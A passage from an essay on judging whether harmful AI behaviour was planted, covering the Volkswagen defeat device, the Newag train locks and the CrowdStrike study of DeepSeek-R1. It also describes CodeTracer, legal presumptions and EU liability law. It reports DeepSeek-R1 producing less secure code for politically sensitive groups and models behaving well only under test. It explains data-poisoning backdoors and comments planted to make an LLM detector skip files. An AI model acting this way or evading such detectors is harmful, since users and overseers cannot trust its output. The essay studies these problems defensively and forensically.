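Suppose that 1 in 100 harmful behaviours is a plant and the other 99 are accidents. Suppose also that the pattern the manager has seen would turn up in half of all plants (a probability of 0.5) but in only one accident in a thousand (0.001). The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the pattern is under one explanation than under the other, is 0.5 ÷ 0.001 = 500. The theorem multiplies the odds she started with by this ratio:

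- Odds before seeing the pattern: 1 to 99
- Odds afterwards: 500 to 99, or about 5 to 1
- Probability of a plant: 500 ÷ (500 + 99) ≈ 83 per cent

Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 10,000 harmful behaviours, 100 are plants, and 50 of those show the pattern. The other 9,900 are accidents, and about 10 of those show it. So 50 of the roughly 60 cases that look like this one are plants.

A careful planter would avoid producing such a pattern. The bribed engineer could falsify the records to resemble a common clerical slip, so that the refusals look just like the result of careless data entry. If the pattern is equally likely to come from a plant or an accident, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of a plant stays at 1 per cent. Behaviour is therefore good evidence of a plant only when the planter was clumsy.

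The answer also changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Share of harmful behaviours that are plants | Probability of the pattern if it is a plant | Probability if it is an accident | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 34% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1% |

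People are most likely to misjudge the probability that an accident would produce the pattern, because a pattern can seem impossible to explain until someone thinks of the explanation. The bank could estimate this probability by training a thousand loan models on data it trusts, each with different random starting numbers, and counting how many become biased against the estate. *Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020), an early framework for investigating AI that someone has made "malicious by design", similarly suggests comparing how likely the suspect system and other models are to have made these decisions. But if the bank retrained on the contractor's own files, it would reproduce any corruption in them and learn only that the fault lay in the data.

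Records can change the result far more than behaviour does. Suppose an investigation would find an incriminating email in one plant in five, but a misleading one in only one accident in 10,000. Finding such an email multiplies the odds of a plant by 2,000 and raises its probability from 83 per cent to about 99.99. Not finding one lowers it only to about 80, because most planters wouldn't have left an email to find. If the search was thorough enough to find something in nine plants out of ten, finding nothing would lower the probability from 83 per cent to about 34. A company's claim that there is no proof against it is therefore stronger if investigators have searched its files.

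Likelihood ratios can safely be multiplied in this way only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. The refusals on the estate and the lender's extra customers, for example, are nearly the same fact, so counting both would exaggerate the case. The 83 per cent is also the probability that somebody planted the behaviour, not that the contractor's directors did. Whether it is high enough to justify cancelling a contract or convicting someone depends on the standard of proof for each.

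### Volkswagen's two modes

The Volkswagen emissions fraud had every sign of being deliberate. In its 2017 *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen pleaded guilty and accepted a statement of facts. American regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run in place, and followed a published sequence of speeds. The cars' software detected this sequence, and on the road it switched to a second mode, in which the car sometimes emitted nitrogen oxides at 35 times the legal limit. Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 of these cars in the United States from 2009 to 2015.

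The behaviour of Volkswagen's diesel cars didn't by itself show whether their excess emissions were deliberate. By March 2014 researchers at West Virginia University had tested three diesel cars on the road and found that two of them, both Volkswagen models, emitted up to about 40 times the limit. When California's regulator asked Volkswagen why, the company's staff blamed driving patterns and technical problems and offered a series of fixes. These explanations were false but plausible, because a car's emissions do depend on how people drive it. The discussions went on for well over a year. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed his superiors and told the regulator that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer and on the road.

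The internal records made an innocent explanation hard to believe. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that a function they were borrowing from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning it existed to defeat the test, and that they could not use it in that form for the American project. Other engineers objected that autumn. At a meeting in November a supervisor decided to go ahead anyway and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

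Volkswagen's response when the software went wrong is also evidence that the two modes were deliberate, because its engineers made the software better at recognising a test when they could have removed the modes as a bug. In 2012 parts of some cars' exhaust systems began to fail, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much strain on the hardware. They explained this to two supervisors, who each told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. In 2013 a supervisor approved a change that used the angle of the steering wheel to help recognise a test, since nobody steers a car on a dynamometer. Volkswagen then installed this in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars.

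Some of this evidence was nearly lost as Volkswagen prepared to confess. One of its lawyers made remarks that several employees took as a suggestion to destroy documents, and some of them did. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files and itself reported the destruction. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* lists obstruction of justice as one of the company's three felonies. The criminal fine was 2.8 billion dollars.

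Regulators could act against the cars without proving intent. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the Clean Air Act prohibits the software regardless of why it was written. A manufacturer has to disclose and justify any feature that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls in response. If the feature weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage, it is an illegal "defeat device". Prosecutors needed the emails and meetings to prove the conspiracy charge. Under a similar rule for loan models, the bank wouldn't have to prove intent, but the rule would be harder to apply because even an honest contractor can't list everything its model has learned, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had written every condition in their software.

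The company also admitted that its employees had acted within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. That ruled out the defence that worked for Morrisons, whose auditor had acted out of a grudge. But the supervisors in the statement of facts all ranked below the management board, and the statement does not establish what the board knew.

### Newag's trains

The Polish train manufacturer Newag is in a dispute over similar evidence. Its Impuls electric trains kept breaking down after independent workshops had serviced them. One workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), hired the security research group Dragon Sector to examine the software in the trains' onboard controllers. The researchers concluded that someone had deliberately programmed the software to immobilise a train under certain conditions, and they got the affected trains running again. Newag denies all the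 allegations.

The reported conditions are specific. According to Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts To Make Train Repairs*, the software stopped a train if satellite positioning showed it had spent time at an independent repair company, or if someone had replaced certain parts with ones lacking manufacturer-approved serial numbers. Rollingstock World's *Newaggate* adds that trains failed after travelling a million kilometres, and that several would not start after 21 November 2022 for no apparent reason. In *Newag admits*, for the Polish news site OKO.press, Woźniak writes that the conditions seem to have been chosen to catch trains after independent maintenance, and that Poland's computer emergency response team found the researchers' conclusions trustworthy.

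Some of these conditions are better evidence of intent than others. A manufacturer might have a safety reason to check the serial numbers of parts or to require an inspection after a million kilometres, but it is hard to think of an engineering reason for a train to stop working because it was parked at a competitor's workshop. Newag is the obvious beneficiary, since it would get more repair work if customers thought its rivals had broken the trains.

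Newag hasn't tried to justify the locks. In its chronology of the affair, *Biała księga chronologia* (January 2025), the company says its software is and always has been free of anything designed to make a product age. An earlier statement, quoted in Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie*, was narrower. Newag complained that nobody had produced evidence that Newag itself had deliberately installed faulty software, and said it had been reporting unauthorised interference with the trains' software to the authorities since 2022. On this account, the locks might exist, but somebody else would have installed them.

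If someone other than Newag added the locks, the obvious suspects were the researchers who had opened up the software. RAILTARGET, a railway news site, reports that Newag's lawsuit accused them of unauthorised interventions, but Woźniak reports that Newag has since admitted the researchers did not modify the software in the trains. RAILTARGET also reports that other operators, mostly regional railways, described similar problems once the story was public. An outsider would have needed access to trains at several companies to cause all of these failures, whereas Newag supplied software to all of them. Outside tampering is therefore less likely, but still possible. This evidence also doesn't show whether Newag's management ordered the locks or an employee added them alone.

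*Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reported in July 2024 that Newag had sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement, seeking 1.37 million euros, and that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and damages. The case opened on 28 August. Separately, Poland's National Prosecutor had told the speaker of parliament that February that regional prosecutors in Kraków were investigating whether someone had misled the users of several dozen Newag trains, causing them financial loss (Prokurator Krajowy, 2024). About two years after the first reports, Techdirt wrote that Newag was still suing the people who had exposed it.

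Newag's critics base their case on the software and on who stood to gain. Newag's development records could show who wrote the conditions and what reason they gave. Volkswagen's files showed the same for its emissions software, but only after the company had confessed.

### Conditions that nobody wrote

The trains ran ordinary software, so someone must have written the condition about a workshop's coordinates, whoever that was. A trained model can acquire a condition that looks just as deliberate without anyone having planted it.

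A model can pick up any feature that helps it fit its training examples, even one that makes no sense. Suppose the bank once ran a promotion for loans of exactly 7,777 dollars. A dishonest broker brought in most of the customers, and nearly all of them defaulted. A model trained on those records might refuse anyone who asks for 7,777 dollars. To an investigator who had never heard of the promotion, the number would look like a trigger. Such strange rules are most likely where the data is thin, because a few unusual cases can determine what the model learns.

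Training can also change behaviour that nobody was trying to change, because the same weights are used for many purposes. In experiments from early 2025, researchers trained a chatbot to write insecure code without warning its users, and it began to express hostile views on subjects unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

A model can behave differently under test without anyone having planned it. If a developer rewards the model for behaving well in exercises that all look alike, it may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble them. Such a difference is therefore weaker evidence of intent than car software that checks the steering wheel to detect a test, which is close to proof.

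### DeepSeek and the sensitive names

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a pattern that could be either a plant or a side effect. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added short, irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Taiwan". They paired each task with 121 combinations of these descriptions and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. A second AI model then scored the code for security. On 85 answers that a human also checked, it correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable 91 per cent of the time.

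DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases without any such description, and in 27.2 per cent when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 43 per cent, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50 per cent. The model answered each combination 250 times, so it wrote about 68 flawed programs for the Tibet prompt, where the ordinary rate would give 48. Some of the 121 combinations tested will look bad by chance, but mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

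In a follow-up test, the researchers asked the model for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. It built one with a sign-up form and an administrator's page but no check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the page and read the members' data. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

CrowdStrike said it didn't have enough information to determine the cause, and it thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. The pattern could still look like sabotage, because the condition is specific and the Chinese government might well benefit if groups it regards as enemies ran insecure software. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political* reported that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" its compliance with Chinese regulations, a word that implies a purpose.

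CrowdStrike suggests emergent misalignment as an explanation. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have added training to make the model comply. That training may have taught the model to associate names like Falun Gong with something bad, and the association may have spread to tasks with no political content, including programming. Nobody has shown that this happened in DeepSeek's case, but it would explain the pattern without deliberate sabotage.

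Political training would also explain the choice of names, which is the most suspicious part of the pattern. Someone who wanted to harm Beijing's opponents would pick Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but political training would single out the same names, so the match does little to separate the two explanations. If, again for illustration, such a pattern had a probability of 0.3 under sabotage and 0.1 as a side effect, the likelihood ratio would be 3. A starting probability of 1 per cent for sabotage would then rise only to about 3 per cent. The size of the effect doesn't help much either, because a saboteur might have wanted an increase bigger than eight percentage points, or might have kept it small to avoid attention.

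DeepSeek-R1's refusals look much more deliberate. It declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. CrowdStrike could read the model's intermediate reasoning, and in some of these cases the model called Falun Gong a sensitive group, drew up a detailed plan for the code anyway, and then gave a one-line refusal. The researchers ran the downloaded model itself, which ruled out an outside filter, and concluded that the refusals came from the weights.

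If CrowdStrike is right, DeepSeek intended the political training but not the insecure code that resulted from it. It would be responsible for the training as a deliberate choice. For the insecure code it would be at most careless, and how careless would depend on whether it should have tested for side effects. Now that CrowdStrike has published its findings, a developer that trains a model the same way and doesn't check the code it writes will find it harder to claim it didn't know about the risk.

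### Tracing bad behaviour to its source

An investigator who has more than the model's answers can sometimes find out where a behaviour came from. Schneider and Breitinger sort the evidence by what the investigator can obtain. Training data can suggest malice by itself, for example if it contains material that an honest developer would have no reason to include, and it can be used to build an approximate copy of a missing model. Records of a system's past inputs and outputs show what it decided, which may differ from what its developer trained it to do. An investigator with access to the system can ask it new questions, but a culprit may have reset it to its original state after the harm. In their example, someone changes a delivery drone's instructions so that it drops its parcel on a person, then changes them back.

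A method published in July 2026 traces bad behaviour to particular training examples. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, studied models that suggest the next lines of a program as a programmer types. An attacker puts poisoned code in public repositories and makes it look popular, and a company then trains its model on it. When the trigger appears, the model suggests something unsafe, such as code that doesn't check whether it has connected to the genuine server. After a user reports one of these suggestions, the researchers' system, CodeTracer, works in three steps:

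1. A language model reads the bad suggestion and writes a description of the flaw, including the disguises it might take. The researchers call this a fingerprint.
2. A search program splits every training file into separate functions, compares each with the bad code, and keeps the 500 files that contain the closest matches.
3. The language model compares each of these files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

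The researchers tested CodeTracer on eight kinds of attack and three kinds of security flaw. They hid 20 poisoned files (140 in one kind of attack) among 80,000 clean ones, and CodeTracer missed at most 3 per cent of the poisoned files. The ten rival methods usually missed more than half. CodeTracer also still worked when the attackers knew how it worked and padded the malicious functions with irrelevant code, or added comments telling the language model not to analyse them. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents.

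CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. That is less than 0.1% of the 80,000 files, but only 20 files were poisoned. In one test it flagged nearly all of the 20 poisoned files along with 40 clean ones, so about two in three flagged files were clean. The arithmetic is the same as in the bank manager's case. CodeTracer was about 2,000 times more likely to flag a poisoned file than a clean one, but there were 4,000 times as many clean files.

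Most of the 60 files would belong to programmers who had poisoned nothing. This matters a great deal if the company wants to accuse someone, but it hardly matters for repairing the model, because the company can delete all 60 files and lose almost nothing. When the researchers removed the files that CodeTracer had identified, the attacks succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time.

Gao and colleagues ask "who planted the bug?", but CodeTracer finds a set of files and doesn't determine whether anybody acted deliberately. They assume that a backdoor caused the bad suggestion. But plenty of honest programmers switch off a security check while testing and forget to switch it back on, and the resulting file can teach a model the same habit as a poisoned one. Gao and colleagues also assume that users report honestly. They acknowledge that someone could invent a report to throw suspicion on another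 person's code, so they suggest that a human review reports.

Even when someone certainly poisoned a file, the file may not show who did it. The account that published it may have a false name, or a stranger may have taken over the account. The programmer may have copied the code from elsewhere without noticing the flaw. Someone at the company that trained the model may have chosen the file because of what it contained, and that person's name would not appear in it.

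The bank would also have trouble using CodeTracer, because the tool is meant for the company that trained the model and has the training files. Here that company is the contractor, which is also a suspect. If the directors ordered the refusals, they could hand over a clean set of files or say that they had kept none. The method also assumes that the developer started from a clean model. If the contractor built on a downloaded model that already had a backdoor, the backdoor would not have come from any of the contractor's own files.

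If the contractor cooperates, tracing could lead the bank to the falsified loan records, and the contractor's logs might show whose account changed them. But several engineers may have known the password, and the account's owner may have believed he was correcting errors. A payment to him from the high-interest lender would be much better evidence of his intent.

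## How much a presumption of good faith can carry

Few buyers look for a payment like that. The bank assumed that the contractor it hired was honest, and companies that buy models commonly assume the same about developers. A presumption of good faith means treating a developer as honest until there is evidence that it is not, but people who invoke it can mean different things. They may believe that malicious developers are rare, think it fair that anyone who alleges malice should have to prove it, or simply have decided to rely on the developer without checking its work.

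If the bank asks to inspect the training data, the contractor's director might reply that his firm is innocent until proven guilty. This is a bad argument because it confuses whether the firm did something wrong with whether the bank should use the model. The bank has made no accusation and only wants to answer the second question.

### How rare malice is

There are good reasons to believe that malice is rare. A contractor that wants repeat business would lose most of it if a customer found something it had hidden in a system, and several employees might have to keep the secret for years. A manager who treated every supplier as a likely saboteur would nearly always be wrong, and honest suppliers would probably prefer to work elsewhere.

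But the record contains only the plants that people have found. Suppose nobody has found one in the work of 3,000 past contractors. The rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb for when no cases have been found, divides 3 by the number of contractors to give an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence. Here the limit is about 0.1 per cent of contractors. That assumes every plant comes to light. If only one in ten does, the limit rises to 1 per cent, and for plants that nobody can detect, the record provides no limit.

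The record also comes mostly from jobs where a plant would have earned little. Suppose a contractor with no scruples thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a customer will catch it, and that being caught would cost it $20 million in fines and lost business. The expected cost of planting something is then $2 million. Selling crooked loan approvals for a total of $300,000 isn't worth the risk, so this contractor behaves like an honest one. If the plant would earn $50 million, the risk is well worth taking. A thousand clean contracts of the smaller kind can't show how many contractors would resist the larger sum, because dishonest contractors would have behaved honestly on those jobs too.

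A large gain also attracts outsiders. The more a lender could earn from a model, the more it can afford to pay one of the contractor's engineers, so the directors' honesty offers less protection. It is therefore reasonable to believe that malice is rare for a small bank's loan model, but much less so for a model that handles lending for half a country's banks.

### Who has to prove it

The main justification for the fairness rule is that an honest contractor can't prove its innocence, so the rule doesn't depend on malice being rare. Because some backdoors are undetectable, even a contractor that opened its whole model to inspection couldn't prove that nothing was hidden there. If contractors had to prove that before anyone would clear them, all of them would fail, and a rival could ruin any of them with a rumour.

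One objection to presuming good faith, as with fault-based liability, is that the contractor holds most of the evidence. The usual legal remedy is to divide the burden of proof. The accuser must first produce enough evidence to make the claim plausible, and the accused must then open its files. An honest contractor can open its files, although it can't prove that nothing is hidden in its weights.

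The rule also isn't evidence of anything. If a court acquits the engineer because the prosecution didn't prove its case, the court hasn't found that he is honest, and a bank would be wrong to treat the acquittal as evidence that he is.

### Enough to stop, too little to punish

How much proof a decision needs depends on how bad it would be to get it wrong. English and American criminal courts convict only if the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while in most civil cases a claimant need only show that her account is more likely than not. Courts avoid putting a number on the criminal standard, but the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone implied one when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent engineer is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when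 the probability of guilt, p, satisfies p × 1 > (1 − p) × 10, which means p must be above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

The bank's decision to suspend the model has different costs. Suppose processing applications by hand for a month costs $50,000 whether or not the model contains a plant, and leaving a planted model running for that month would cost $5 million. Since $50,000 is 1 per cent of $5 million, suspending the model is worthwhile if the probability that it contains a plant is above 1 per cent.

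| Decision | What a mistake costs | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Convict the engineer | Convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one | About 91% |
| Order compensation | Mistakes in either direction are equally bad | 50% |
| Suspend the model for a month | A needless pause costs $50,000, and a missed plant costs $5 million | 1% |

In the earlier worked example, the pattern of refusals gave an 83 per cent probability that the behaviour was planted under one assumption about how common planted behaviours are, and 33 per cent under another. At 83 per cent, the evidence might be enough for a civil claim but not for a criminal conviction. At 33 per cent it is too weak for either, but the bank would be foolish to leave the model running. The case against any particular engineer is weaker, because several people could have planted the behaviour.

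A threshold as low as 1 per cent will often hurt innocent contractors, because most of the suspensions it triggers could turn out to be unnecessary. The bank can reduce this harm by paying the contractor's fee during the suspension, keeping its suspicions private and restoring the model if it finds an innocent cause. A private suspension accuses nobody, so it needs less evidence than a public label, which comes much closer to an accusation. The US government applied such a label in 2026 when it called the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

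### When a check is worth its price

Relying on someone is a decision, so it can be reasonable even for a person who has doubts. The bank also relies on the makers of its computers, the firm that cleans its offices and the accountants who check its books. It can't investigate them all, and it would have to rely on any investigators it hired. It might sensibly give a trivial task to a contractor it half distrusts, but insist on checking one it thinks is almost certainly honest when a great deal is at stake.

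Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a model contains a plant, before anyone has noticed anything odd. A check costs $200,000 and catches half of all plants. On average, the check saves the probability of a plant × the share of plants it catches × the possible loss. These figures are only illustrative:

| Possible loss | Expected loss without a check | Average saving from the check | Is it worth $200,000? |
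|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50,000 | $25,000 | No |
| $400 million | $400,000 | $200,000 | It breaks even |
| $5 billion | $5 million | $2.5 million | Yes |

The contractor is equally trustworthy in every row. If its director complains that the bank no longer trusts him, the bank can truthfully reply that its opinion of him hasn't changed, but it now uses his model for something that could cost it a hundred times as much.

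In practice, the probability of a plant wouldn't stay at 0.1 per cent, because a model that can cause larger losses usually offers larger gains to a planter. Even for a loss of $50 million, the check becomes worthwhile once that probability rises above 0.8 per cent. But a contractor that knows what the check involves can design a plant to pass it. If the check catches only 5 per cent of such plants, it saves $250,000 on average when $5 billion is at stake, which barely covers its price.

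Passing this check doesn't remove the need for trust, because a model that passes still has about a 0.05 per cent chance of containing a plant. With $5 billion at stake, a second check of the same quality would save an expected $1.25 million more, a third $625,000 and a fourth about $312,000, while a fifth would cost more than it saved. That calculation assumes that each check looks for different signs. If all four use the same method, the other three will miss any plant that the first missed, and the bank will have spent $600,000 on them without reducing its risk.

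A larger problem with leaving this calculation to the bank is that the bank may not bear the loss. If a plant in a widely used model would cost $5 billion in total but cost the bank only $50 million, a manager who counts only the bank's money will skip the check. The rest would fall on other banks and on customers like the nurse, who never agreed to rely on the contractor and probably doesn't know it exists. Whether she can recover her money then depends on what courts presume about the software.

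### The English presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a UK government call for evidence on reforming the rule, summarises it as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

The law used to be close to the opposite. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a document produced by a computer had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that misuse of the computer had made the document inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly at the time, or that any fault hadn't affected the document. The Law Commission recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal the section without replacing it, and the presumption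 has applied since 2000. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on the evidence must still prove that the software was working.

The presumption became notorious because of Horizon, the accounting system used by the Post Office and the subpostmasters who ran its local branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the system, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. That is a rise from about 8 a year to about 56. Either subpostmasters had suddenly become far more dishonest, or the new software explained the increase. The Post Office could see all the cases, while each court saw only the one before it. Parliament quashed convictions of this kind by statute in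 May 2024.

People disagree about how much the presumption itself contributed. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the courts had received Horizon evidence on the presumption that it couldn't be faulty. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted the presumption, but adds that others think it effectively reverses the burden of proof. Both could be right, because a court can take a computer's accuracy for granted without citing a rule, and the defendant still has to explain the missing money.

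Reform has been slow. The government's call for evidence, which closed on 15 April 2025, proposed to cover software-generated evidence, including AI output, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reported that in February 2026 a minister, Lord Stockwood, spoke of work to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion".

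The following month the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption. It would have allowed computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She withdrew the amendment because the government preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure and the guidance for prosecutors. The bill has since become law.

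The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that the committee approved draft changes to the rules on hearsay and sent them to ministers, who were to consult the peers who had taken part in the debate. The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect on 5 October and did not change the hearsay rules, so the presumption remained in place into the autumn.

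The committee worried about "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer was working. That is a fair objection to section 69, which would now cover a great deal of routine evidence, but a weaker one to Chakrabarti's amendment, which required proof only after a reasonable challenge. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer, also pointed out that other countries manage with stricter rules. According to Westminster Brief, he cited a letter in which the minister said that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German systems must pass formal tests before anyone can rely on their output.

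The reform could help a bank customer if prosecutors used a model's output against her. Suppose the model flags the nurse's application as fraudulent and prosecutors charge her with lying about her income. Under the present rule, she has to show that the model may have been faulty. Under Chakrabarti's amendment, she would only have to raise a reasonable challenge, and the prosecution would then have to satisfy the court that the model was reliable.

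This would have helped the subpostmasters more than it would help her, because Horizon had faults, while the contractor's model has a backdoor that was planted deliberately. The prosecution could truthfully say that the model did well in the bank's tests. An expert could honestly testify that it was working properly, since a backdoor does what its maker intended. The presumption that a computer was working correctly concerns malfunctions, and a court that relies on it to trust the output also presumes, perhaps without noticing, that the developer was honest.

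The nurse would need the contractor's training data and records to challenge that second presumption. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the March debate, Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, raised the same difficulty when she asked how people could make their case without proper access to the system behind the evidence. The reform concerns criminal trials, so it also wouldn't help the nurse's claim to her 2,000 dollars. Arbuthnot asked the minister to follow it with a change to the civil rules.

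### What a European court may presume

European Union law deals more directly with the problem of access. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. Normally the injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive eases this burden because manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person" (quoted in the National Law Review).

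A claimant can ask the court for evidence the defendant holds if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The defendant must then disclose the relevant evidence it has, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court must consider trade secrets and can protect them, but they don't give the defendant an automatic right to refuse. If the cost and effort are proportionate, the court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand, which would help a claimant who might otherwise receive 13 billion weights with no explanation.

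The court must presume that the product is defective if any one of these conditions holds:

1. The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to disclose.
2. The claimant shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk of the damage she suffered.
3. The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage, during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

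Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely but, even after disclosure, faces excessive difficulties in proving it, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

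For hidden functionality, the presumption that follows a failure to disclose is probably the most useful, because a contractor that refuses to produce its training files no longer benefits from the gap in the evidence. The condition about obvious malfunctions will rarely help, since anyone who hides functionality in a system takes care that nothing looks obvious. The fallback suits a complicated model, but how much it helps depends on the country. A German judge must ordinarily be convinced that a fact is true, so a rule that requires only likelihood lowers the standard of proof considerably. It may change little where civil courts already decide on what is more likely than not. The directive also gives no special protection against a contractor that hands over a false set of files.

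A claimant may not always have to prove that her own bank's copy of the model contains a backdoor. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a device could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an abnormally high failure rate, even without proof that that particular device was faulty. If investigators found backdoors in several of a contractor's models, customers of its other clients could argue that the same reasoning applied to the models those clients use. But the ruling concerned implants whose failure can kill a patient, and a court might not extend it to a loan model.

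The contractor would have fewer excuses than under a negligence rule. It couldn't reduce its liability by blaming a stranger who poisoned its data, because the directive doesn't allow a third party's act to reduce a manufacturer's liability. It could avoid liability if it proved that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time would not have let anyone discover the defect. This defence might work for a contractor that unknowingly built on someone else's undetectable backdoor, but it should not work for directors who had ordered the backdoor, since the defect was discoverable from their own records.

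None of this helps the nurse recover her 2,000 dollars, because the directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, with exceptions for the defective product itself and for property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally.

Extra interest on a loan is a purely financial loss and isn't on the list. If the refusal had caused her medically recognised depression, she could claim for that and for the money she lost because of it. The bank couldn't claim for its own losses under the directive, because only natural persons can.

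Timing would also exclude the model that refused her. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and the bank's model was already in use. A correction in May settled that date. The directive works through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December, according to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*. If a government is late, its citizens generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

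The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, might have suited the nurse better. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in such claims (Council of the European Union, 2024). Because it would have supported claims under national law, it could have covered her extra interest wherever national law compensates that kind of loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A customer with a purely financial loss must therefore rely on her own country's law of negligence or contract, and if the contractor refuses to disclose its files, the new directive doesn't require the court to presume anything against the contractor.

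## Two courts on whether a supplier's power to alter a model makes it a risk

Product liability compensates people after a product has harmed them, but a buyer that distrusts its supplier wants to act sooner. In March 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, formally designated the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Department argued that Anthropic could hide something in its model, Claude, and that it no longer trusted the company not to. Nobody had found anything hidden in the model. Two federal courts ruled on the designation within a month of each other, one for Anthropic and one against.

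### A contract with two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company in July 2025. Anthropic's terms of use for the Department had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

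That autumn the Department asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't address the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Department held that the military decides which lawful operations to carry out and that no vendor should have a veto.

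On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. Challenges under one of them go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed one case there and another in California.

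### From a kill switch to a poisoned update

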